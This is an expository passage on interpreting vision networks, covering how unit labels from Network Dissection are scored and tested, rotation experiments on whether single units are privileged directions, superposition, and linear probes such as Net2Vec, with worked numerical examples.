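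Less drastic changes, such as probing with a different dataset, can also change a unit's specific label. La Rosa and colleagues credit this observation to *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Their own general findings, such as the default labels at low activations, held on other datasets, so conclusions about a whole layer may be safer than the label of any one unit.

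Even two samples from the same collection can give different labels if a concept is rare. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this sampling error. For the IoU of a single concept, the measured value differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both.

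One of their simulated concepts appears in 0.1% of images, while the unit is active in 5%. Among 10,000 images, 10 would show the concept, 500 would activate the unit and 9 would do both. The IoU is 9/501 = 0.018, and n is 501. At 95% confidence, the limit on the error is 0.061, more than three times the score. If the limit must hold for 1,197 concepts at once, it grows to 0.10. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. The calculation also treats each image as one yes-or-no observation, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels. This gives it many more data points, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

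### Testing a finished label

A high IoU shows that a label was the best match on the images used to find it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing the label on new images. A text-to-image model generates pictures of the concept, such as 50 pictures of a submarine, and the researcher compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. The main score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the difference between the unit's average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

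Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. Across four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. They then compared three labelling methods, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, on units just before the output. INVERT picks the dataset label whose images the unit separates best from all others, and MILAN uses a small trained network to write a description. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

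Some of these differences come from the test. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so it has an advantage when AUC is the measure. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas", which an image generator may not draw well. The vocabulary also affected the scores. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a labelling method based on a language model, reports that Kopf and colleagues had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the word lists of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, which raised both methods' scores. Its own comparison uses the original lists.

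The scores themselves also have a problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate it in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their example unit is active on pets, which are the first three images.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
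| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU singles out "pet", because the first share can't distinguish it from "animal", which is too general, and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. The first share was called the precision of a unit's mask in the earlier examples, but Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit is active.

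They turned this example into two tests for 18 scores. The missing labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, and the extra labels test adds random false labels until the concept has twice as many as before. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five scores clearly passed: IoU, F1-score (which is closely related to IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

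Failures usually occurred because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active in 10 of 10,000 images and its label fits exactly those 10. Extending the label to 10 wrong images lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999, because the label is still correct for the other 9,980 images, but it lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

Both scores in *CoSy* failed the missing labels test. Generated pictures of black cats would strongly activate a unit that responds to all cats, so the label "black cat" could score as well as "cat". A good score shows that a concept activates the unit but doesn't rule out that many other things do too. Another measure, the share of active images that fit the label, failed the extra labels test in every case. The workers' 71% acceptance of the conv5 labels rests on a similar measure, so it is weak evidence of whether the labels were too broad.

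IoU therefore performs well, but it isn't the best score. Oikarinen and colleagues also used known correct labels to test how well each score separated correct labels from incorrect ones. Correlation came first with 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and the area under the precision-recall curve with 0.84. IoU and F1 shared fourth place with 0.81. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that reducing each activation to "high" or "not high" discards useful information. The ranking applies only to the scores, not to Network Dissection's labels, which Kopf and colleagues didn't include in their main comparison.

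People can also test labels if they see images that activate the unit weakly as well as strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used workers' answers to estimate the correlation between a label and a unit's activations. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show a concept, workers with this error rate would correctly identify 87 of them and wrongly report the concept in 1,287 others. The study reduced the problem by combining several answers with an image-text model's estimate. It also showed workers the most informative images, and the two steps together cut the cost from about $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", produced the best labels overall. Like the formulas of Mu and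 Andreas, it can give a unit more than one concept.

### Practical checks

A researcher who wants to rely on a unit's label can repeat the scoring with a second concept set that includes names for whatever the unit's strongest images share but the first set lacks. La Rosa and Gilpin did this for a unit that seemed to respond to shop windows. ADE20K had no such label, and the search had chosen "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093. The score rose once they added "shop" and "shop window". If the label changes from "CD player" to "video player", the researcher might use a broader name. A change from a bird to a pool table suggests that the probe images are unsuitable.

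Repeating the labelling with a second threshold, such as 2% instead of 0.5%, shows whether a label describes more than the very highest activations. The scores need a baseline, because larger masks overlap more with everything. If the mask covers a fraction m of the area and the concept a fraction c, the IoU expected by chance is mc/(m + c − mc). Running the procedure on an untrained copy of the network also helps, because a label that appears there too probably doesn't depend on training.

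The last check is to choose the label on one half of the images and score it on the other. Concepts that entered a long formula by coincidence should then stop improving the score. The held-out images should include examples of the concept that don't activate the unit, as well as close alternatives, such as white cats and black dogs for the label "black cat". If several labels score almost equally well, the researcher can draw many random samples of the images and label the unit again on each. Yan and colleagues use this kind of resampling to give each unit a set of possible concepts instead of a single name.

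## Testing whether single units are special directions

Every label discussed so far belongs to a single unit, which makes sense only if units are better places to look for concepts than other directions in the same activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in an early and influential experiment, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could find no difference between individual units in high layers and random combinations of those units, and concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

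### Judging a direction by its strongest images

In AlexNet and in networks trained on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues took the images with the highest values for a unit and looked for something they had in common. They then did the same for random directions. The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as often as those for a unit.

However, looking only at the strongest images is a weak test of whether a direction matches a concept. Suppose that dogs and cars are equally common, and that unit A responds only to dogs and unit B only to cars, both with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. Along the direction 0.8 × A + 0.6 × B, dogs reach values of up to 8 and cars only up to 6. Every image above 6 shows a dog, so anyone who looks only at the strongest images will call this a dog direction. But a threshold of 3 marks 62.5% of the dogs and 50% of the cars, so cars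 make up 44% of the marked area. A random direction in a layer of 256 units gives a few units a large weight by chance, so its strongest images can look alike for the same reason.

### Rotating the units of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with alignment scores, which also include the images further down the list. They reasoned that if concepts lie along most directions, replacing the units with other directions should leave the number of matched concepts about the same, even if the concepts change. If training has lined concepts up with the units, the number should fall.

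They used the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position of the activation maps, the units' values form a list z of 256 numbers. Bau and colleagues multiplied every such list by the same 256 by 256 matrix Q:

z' = Qz

Each new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones, so each row of Q defines a new "unit" with its own activation map. Q is orthogonal, which means it rotates the space without stretching it. They chose Q at random by filling a matrix with normally distributed numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length 1. This procedure makes every rotation equally likely.

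After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. A long-trained version of this layer had 61, so an 80% fall would leave about 12. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 applies the full rotation. In a plane, if Q turned the axes by 90 degrees, Q^0.5 would turn them by 45. The number of detectors fell as α increased.

The rotation doesn't change what the network can do, because the transpose Qᵀ reverses it. If g is all the later layers, g(Qᵀz') gives exactly the original answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to pool5, reset the three layers after it and retrained those layers on Places365. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original pool5 activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

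Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The Places365 network lost more, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its having more detectors to begin with.

They also compared the best unit in the original conv5 with the best of the 256 combinations in a rotated copy for each of five concepts. For most of these concepts, the single unit had both the higher IoU and the more consistent images. Heads were an exception, because the strongest images for the best combination looked highly consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. The same thing happens in the example with dogs and cars, and it explains how Szegedy and colleagues could have found random directions as interpretable as units.

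The experiment therefore refutes the idea that units in this layer are no better than random directions. It does not establish whether units are the best directions, because the "best linear combination" in the comparison of concepts was only the best of 256 random ones. A combination trained to find heads might well detect them better than the head unit does. The result also does not show that concepts usually have their own units, since most of Broden's 1,197 concepts had no detector even before the rotation.

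### Why a linear probe cannot see the rotation

A linear probe gives the same result before and after the rotation. Suppose the probe predicts a concept from wᵀz + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant. For the rotated layer, take the weights w' = Qw. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing,

w'ᵀz' = (Qw)ᵀ(Qz) = wᵀQᵀQz = wᵀz

Every prediction stays the same. Researchers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty) to keep a probe from fitting noise, but this sum doesn't change either:

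‖w'‖² = wᵀQᵀQw = ‖w‖²

Every probe on the original layer therefore corresponds to a probe on the rotated layer with the same errors and the same penalty, and vice versa, so the best probes for the two layers are equally good.

A layer with four units shows how an alignment score can fall at the same time. Suppose that dogs, cars, trees and lamps take up equal areas and never appear at the same position. Each has one unit, which has the value 1 on its concept and 0 elsewhere. The rotation is half of a Hadamard matrix, a grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other:

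Q = ½ ×
| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

On a patch of dog, the original layer's values are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the rotated layer's values are the first column of Q, (½, ½, ½, ½). The next table gives the rotated layer's values for all four concepts and marks a unit as active if its value is positive.

| New unit | Dog | Car | Tree | Lamp | Active on | Best IoU |
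|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all four | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | dog, tree | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | dog, car | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | dog, lamp | 0.5 |

Before the rotation, every concept had a unit with an IoU of 1, but now the best IoU for any concept is 0.5. A weighted sum of the units with weights (½, −½, ½, −½) still identifies cars exactly. It equals ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 on a car and 0 on each of the other three concepts, where two of the four terms are −¼.

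An IoU of 0.5 is still far above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. In a layer of 256 units with 256 such concepts, the same kind of matrix would make each new unit active on at least 128 of the concepts. The best IoU would be 1/128, about 0.008, so the layer would have no detectors left. The real layer kept about a fifth of its unique detectors, probably because a random rotation gives some units more weight than others and because Network Dissection marks only the highest values.

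A probe with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, can detect the rotation. The weights for cars were (0, 1, 0, 0) before the rotation, with a sum of 1. Afterwards their absolute values add up to 2, and in the layer of 256 units they would add up to 16. An L1 penalty therefore favours concepts that line up with a few units. Rescaling each unit to the same spread before training the probe also makes its results differ before and after the rotation, because the rescaling depends on the axes. With an ordinary L2 probe, however, high accuracy does not show whether the concepts have their own units.

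### What the activation function does to the axes

If a rotated layer works equally well, it is not obvious why training would favour the units' axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the reason lies in the architecture. It calls a basis privileged if the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions. The lists of numbers that language models use to represent words have no privileged basis, because applying any reversible linear transformation to them and undoing it in the next layer's weights gives an identical model with different axes. In a convolutional layer, the ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero separately, so it treats the units' axes differently from other directions.

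Two points in a layer with two units show the difference. The ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so later layers can separate them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before the ReLU changes the points to (0.71, −3.54) and (0.71, −0.71). The ReLU then turns both into (0.71, 0), so no later layer can separate them.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which reversible linear changes a later layer can always undo when they are made before an activation function. For the ReLU, the only such changes reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Without an activation function, a later layer can undo any reversible linear change, including every rotation.

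They checked this on a small five-layer network that sorts images into ten classes. They changed the values just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reordering and rescaling did. This is consistent with the loss of only 0.2 percentage points that Zhou and colleagues measured, because they rotated pool5, which comes after a ReLU and directly before a layer that can absorb the rotation in its weights.

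Godfrey and colleagues also compared networks with the same design trained from different random starting weights. They used a connecting layer to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When the connecting layer could form any weighted combination of units, the joined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, the loss in accuracy stayed below 10% at all but one of the joining points they tried. Separately trained networks therefore seem to have many similar units, which would be surprising if the axes were arbitrary. The remaining gap suggests that the networks also share some combinations of units.

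If the ReLU is what makes units special, rotating a layer without one shouldn't reduce its number of detectors. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with three networks trained on ImageNet. One was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after each shortcut connection adds a block's input to its output. The other two, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt of similar size, have no activation function after that addition.

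| Network | Activation function on the block's output | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | none | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The AlexNet result thus holds in the ordinary ResNet-50, a much deeper network, but not in the other two. The number of interpretable units also rose with rotation in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50.

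These results fit the theory, but the two networks without the activation function had far fewer units that matched a concept even before the rotation. A rotation could therefore remove few matches, and the number may remain steady simply because it is already close to what random directions give. The theory also doesn't predict the increase in ConvNeXt, since the number should stay the same if no direction is special. An increase means that the units of that layer matched concepts less well than random directions did. Godfrey and colleagues call a similar result inside the blocks surprising.

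The calculation also bears on Bau and colleagues' suspicion that batch normalisation makes rotations easier. According to Godfrey and colleagues, batch normalisation allows extra rescaling of each unit but no rotation. If it does encourage rotated axes, it must do so during training, because the finished network still can't undo a rotation before a ReLU.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the activation function causes the alignment. In ordinary networks, the activation function acts along the units' axes, so their effects can't be separated. Bird designed activation functions that act along other directions. In one of the networks, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. If activations cluster around the units for some reason other than the activation function, they should still do so in this network.

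Bird took two of the chosen directions at a time and rotated a third direction, the "spotlight", through the plane containing them. At each angle, he measured the share of activations within about 26 degrees of the spotlight. In untrained networks, the share was very low at every angle. After training, it rose whenever the spotlight passed one of the activation function's directions. When the function acted along axes other than the units' own, the activations didn't cluster around the units' axes. The layer he examined had no activation function directly before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights.

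This was a small experiment on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input, using handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Bird also left out normalisation and other features of ordinary training that might themselves favour particular axes. Clustering over a whole dataset doesn't show that each axis stands for a concept, although he reports some units that responded to individual concepts.

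Network Dissection is therefore best suited to layers where an activation function acts on each unit separately. Bau and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) that their method relies on interpretable units emerging during training. In a layer without such a function, finding few detectors may mean only that the concepts lie along other directions.

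### More concepts than units

A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, works against this alignment. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to store five input features in two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

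The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for the true feature. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both present with the value 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only the absent feature has a non-zero output. This error matters little if the two features rarely occur together.

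The interference is severe with only two dimensions, but a layer with hundreds of units has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, each of which adds only a little noise to the others. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

If superposition is common in vision networks, the rotation test is incomplete, because it compares the units only with other sets of perpendicular directions. A rotation of 256 units gives only 256 directions, so if the layer represents 400 concepts in superposition, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. The units might then match the concepts better than any other rotation would and still match most of them poorly.

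Directions may not be the right elements either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that, because of the activation function, the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. If concepts were purely directions, a longer activation vector should only mean more of the same concept. But a unit in the next layer that becomes active only when the value along a direction exceeds 2 would be off at 1 and on at 3. La Rosa and colleagues found something similar when they labelled each range of a unit's activations separately and got different concepts.

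### Learning the directions from the activations

The units are better than random directions but perhaps not the best directions, so researchers have looked for better ones. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) learned a rotation from a layer's activations without concept labels. They reasoned that an image patch shows only a few concepts, so only a few directions in a good basis should be active on it.

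In the four-unit example, only one unit was active on each patch before the rotation. Afterwards, four were active on dogs and two on each of the other concepts. A program that reduces the number of active directions would undo the rotation without using any concept labels.

The real method has to prevent some easy but useless solutions. A basis in which no direction is ever active would be perfectly sparse, so one term of the objective rewards at least one confident response per patch. Another term penalises directions that rarely respond, since otherwise a single direction could be the only active one for every patch. The last term rewards a wide gap between active and inactive values. Training starts from the units' own axes and keeps the directions perpendicular.

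Doumanoglou and colleagues used one part of Broden to learn and label the directions and another part to score them. Their two scores don't use a fixed threshold such as 0.04. One is equivalent to the sum of every direction's IoU with its label, and the other is equivalent to the sum of only the best IoU for each different label.

For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the learned basis beat the units on both scores. For a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, it was clearly better on the sum over all directions but only about equal on the sum over different concepts. The extra matches were therefore mostly repeats of concepts that the layer's units already covered. The learned basis also scored higher for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. But when Doumanoglou and colleagues removed the objective's penalty for inactive directions in two networks, the learned basis scored well below the units on the sum over all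 directions in both.

The comparison also changed the thresholds along with the directions. The units had the usual 0.5% threshold, while the learned directions had thresholds learned in training, so some of the improvement may come from the thresholds. Scoring the units with learned thresholds as well would separate the two effects.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their basis with one learned by an earlier method from Broden's object and part labels. The earlier basis covered different concepts much better but had a lower sum over all directions, because it could use only one direction per concept. It had 660 directions in a layer of 512 units, so they couldn't all be perpendicular. The average angle between pairs was 86 degrees in ResNet-18 and 88 degrees in VGG-16, but the closest pairs were only 46 and 58 degrees apart. Most concepts thus had nearly perpendicular directions,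 while a few overlapped heavily. Superposition would require roughly this arrangement, although the probes' training labels also affect the angles.

A sparse autoencoder can look for such directions without labels and isn't limited to one per unit. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations z into a longer list of values h, most of which are zero for any one input. It then rebuilds z as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each value in h. In a common version, training minimises

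‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

where ẑ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how strongly the penalty favours zeros. For the five features in two dimensions, a suitable autoencoder would have five values in h and could assign one to each corner of the pentagon.

Like a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder works equally well if the layer's activations are rotated. If the activations z become Qz, rotating the autoencoder's weights to match keeps both h and the error the same. The autoencoder's penalty applies to h and not to the units, so it gives the units' axes no advantage. If its features match concepts better than the units do, that doesn't contradict the result of Bau and colleagues, because they compared the units only with random directions.

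This comparison needs the same caution about width as the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet, because an autoencoder might have 8,192 features for a layer of 512 units. Scoring 8,192 random directions as well can correct for this.

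## Reading concepts from many units with linear probes

A researcher with labelled images can find a direction for a concept without trying out rotations, by training a linear classifier on the layer. The classifier's weights define the direction. Alain and Bengio (2016) called such classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and used them to compare the layers of a network.

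### What probe accuracy measures

On a layer's activations h, Alain and Bengio trained a classifier of the form

softmax(Wh + b)

to name the class of each image. W holds one list of weights per class and b one constant per class. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each layer gets its own probe. The training problem is convex, which means it has no false minima to get stuck in, so a difference between two layers comes from their activations and not from luck in training the probes.

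Probes on large layers can take up too much memory. The early layers of Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet, produce a few million activations per image, and a single probe on all of them would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random activations per layer for that network. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they reduced each activation map to one number. Smaller inputs also help prevent overfitting. A probe with enough weights could fit even random labels, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

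The table gives the share of validation images that the ResNet-50 probes got wrong. It groups the layers by width and lists the first and last layer of each group.

| Units in the layer | Error, first layer | Error, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

A probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time, hardly better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The error then fell at almost every layer. Deeper layers are also wider, which gives their probes more numbers to work with, but this can't fully explain the drop, because the error fell from 77% to 51% across six layers of the same width.

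The improvement comes from making information easier for a linear classifier to use, since a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two pixels is bright, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are examples and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not. No straight line separates the two groups. If the next layer has the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), their sum is 1 for both examples and 0 for the other two points, so a linear probe can separate them. The probe succeeds even though the layer has lost information by mapping (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point.

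Probes are usually linear so that most of the processing needed to recognise a concept has to happen in the network. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, point out that people can label a concept just by looking at the image, so the pixels already contain it. A powerful enough classifier could therefore find "dog" even in a network that passed the image on unchanged.

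Even untrained layers can make classes easier for a linear probe to separate. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a network with random weights. A good probe result on a trained network is therefore more informative when compared with the result for an untrained copy.

### Training probes on Broden

These probes predicted the classes the networks had learned, but the procedure works with any labels. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a probe for each Broden concept and compared it with the best single unit for that concept, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

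Their segmentation probe marks the region of a concept. It starts from Network Dissection's masks, in which unit k is active wherever its activation Aₖ exceeds its threshold Tₖ. The probe then adds up the weights of the active units:

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

The expression in square brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe marks a position if this value exceeds ½, which happens when the sum is positive. For example, a dog probe might have weights of 1.2 for a fur unit, 0.8 for a leg unit and −1.5 for a hoof unit. Where only the fur and leg units are active, the sum is 2.0 and M is 0.88. Where only the fur and hoof units are active, the sum is −0.3 and M is 0.43, so the probe does not mark the position.

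Because most concepts cover little of an image, training gives their pixels extra weight. If dogs cover 10% of the area, a dog pixel counts nine times as much as a non-dog pixel. Fong and Vedaldi trained segmentation probes for 682 concepts, leaving out scenes and textures, whose labels apply to whole images.

The classification probe only has to say whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It uses the average āₖ of each activation map, without a threshold, and adds a constant b:

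f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σₖ wₖ · āₖ(x) )

Fong and Vedaldi trained these probes for 1,189 concepts, leaving out only eight scenes that had no validation images. They sampled images with and without each concept equally often and measured accuracy on a balanced set, so guessing would score 50%.

For both tasks, they fitted the weights on training images and reported scores on separate validation images. They also chose the best single unit for segmentation on the training images before scoring it on the validation images, a precaution that Network Dissection doesn't take. To test smaller combinations, they trained new weights for only the units with the largest absolute weights in the full probe.

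The segmentation scores aren't comparable with Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Network Dissection counts an error when a dog unit responds to a cat in a photograph without dogs. *Net2Vec* computes the sums for "dog" only over images that contain a dog, so responding to cats in images without dogs doesn't lower the score of either the single unit or the probe.

### Combinations compared with the best unit

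On average, combinations beat single units in every layer of AlexNet. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit.

| Layer | Marking the concept's region | Recognising that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

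Even for a simple concept such as a colour, a combination of units could score up to four times as high as the best single unit. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that single units rarely capture a concept fully.

However, part of the gain in segmentation comes from the 0.5% threshold. This threshold makes a single unit's mask so small that its IoU with an average colour can't exceed about 0.055, but a combination can avoid this limit by joining many masks. A combination could therefore score higher than a unit that responds perfectly to the colour. Using the best threshold for each unit would make the comparison fairer.

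The classification results are better evidence that several units share the information, because the single unit also uses its full range of activations and gets its own weight and constant. They still have a smaller bias against the single unit, because Fong and Vedaldi chose it by its weight in the full probe, and the unit with the largest weight isn't always the one that would do best alone. A unit with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect.

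When a single unit outperformed a combination of units, the cause was usually the training data. In classification at conv5, this happened for 133 concepts, of which 103 had at most 20 training images and all but one had fewer than 100. Choosing one unit out of 256 leaves little room for overfitting, but a probe with 256 weights can fit accidental similarities among 20 images. In segmentation, the concepts were either rare or very small, with an average size below 1% of the image, which is less than two positions on the 13 by 13 maps of conv5. The share of concepts for which a single unit did better rose with depth from 8.4% to 24.3%, but this increase therefore doesn't show that concepts become concentrated in single units.

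Later researchers have often avoided such concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses only the 148 Broden objects that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area. Even then, a probe may learn an object's usual surroundings instead of the object itself.

### How many units a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi varied the number of conv5 units that a probe could use and looked for the point where its score stopped improving. In classification, scenes came close to their best with about 15 units, and most categories levelled off by 50. Segmentation peaked earlier for most concepts:

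| Category | Units at the best segmentation score |
|---|---|
| Materials | 8 |
| Parts | 8 |
| Objects | 16 |
| Colours | 128 |

These scores depend on the probes as much as on the network. For materials and parts, the score fell again when the probe used more than eight units. A well-trained probe should never fit its training images worse with more units, since it can give the extra ones a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training.

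The 128 units for colours are surprising, because colour is the simplest of the four categories. The small masks may explain this. If the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and each mask covers 0.5%, a probe needs at least 18 masks to cover the colour, and more if they overlap. *CE-FAM* (2025), which introduces a method that locates concepts through weighted sums of activation maps, is consistent with this explanation. Its experiments on Broden with ResNets suggest that a few units are enough for colours and that adding more may only add noise.

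### Units that contribute to many concepts

A unit can also be the best choice for several concepts. In conv1, about 15% of the units were the best for at least 20 concepts each in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Many units in the other layers weren't the best for any concept. Some of the concepts that shared a unit were related, such as the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which unit 66 in conv5 responded to.

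Such counts overstate how much units mix unrelated concepts. Every concept is assigned to its best unit, even if that unit matches it poorly. This version of AlexNet has only 64 units in conv1, so the 682 concepts average 10.7 per unit, whatever the units respond to.

Fong and Vedaldi then asked whether the units with the best individual scores also had the largest weights in the segmentation probes. They set negative weights to zero and correlated the rest with the units' IoU scores, separately for each concept. The correlation was significant for 47% of concepts in conv1, 69% in conv2 and about 80% from conv3 onwards. An alignment score therefore gives some idea of how much a unit contributes to a combination. That idea may be rough, because in a layer of 256 units a correlation of only 0.16 is significant at the level they used. In conv1, which has 64 units, the correlation has to reach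 0.32, which could explain part of the increase with depth.

The weights of two probes also show how similarly a layer represents two concepts. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) in segmentation, and "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) in classification. The labels probably cause some of this difference. A segmentation probe for dogs is trained only on photographs with dogs, so its training does little to teach it to exclude cats. In classification, "dog" and "muzzle" apply to many of the same photographs, so their probes are trained on similar labels.

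Adding and subtracting the weights can give sensible results too. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", but with a cosine of only 0.17. Among 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.2 on average. The match is therefore no closer than chance would produce, and the result is interesting only because "sky" is the right answer.

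### Trained combinations and random ones

These results are compatible with the rotation experiment, in which random combinations of conv5 units matched far fewer concepts than the units did. Units can be much better than random directions but worse than directions chosen using labels. A random rotation ignores the concept that a probe's weights are trained to fit. Rotating 256 units gives only 256 directions, and the one closest to the ideal direction for dogs would typically still be about 80 degrees away from it.

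*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) is a newer example of how much the choice of directions matters. It counts Broden detectors for several sets of directions in an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet. Principal component analysis, which picks the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, gave detectors for 50 different concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activations as sums of parts, gave 151. The paper's own method, which learns its directions, gave 208. In a second comparison, the order was the same but the learned directions led by less, with up to 182 concepts against 156 for the factorisation.

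Alignment scores and probes disagree most about self-supervised networks, in which Bau and colleagues had found few object detectors. Fong and Vedaldi tested five of these networks, including networks trained to track objects in videos or predict sound. Combining units multiplied these networks' scores by 5 to 6, compared with 2 to 4 for supervised networks. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. If so, a low detector count partly reflects this spread and is less often a sign that concepts are missing.

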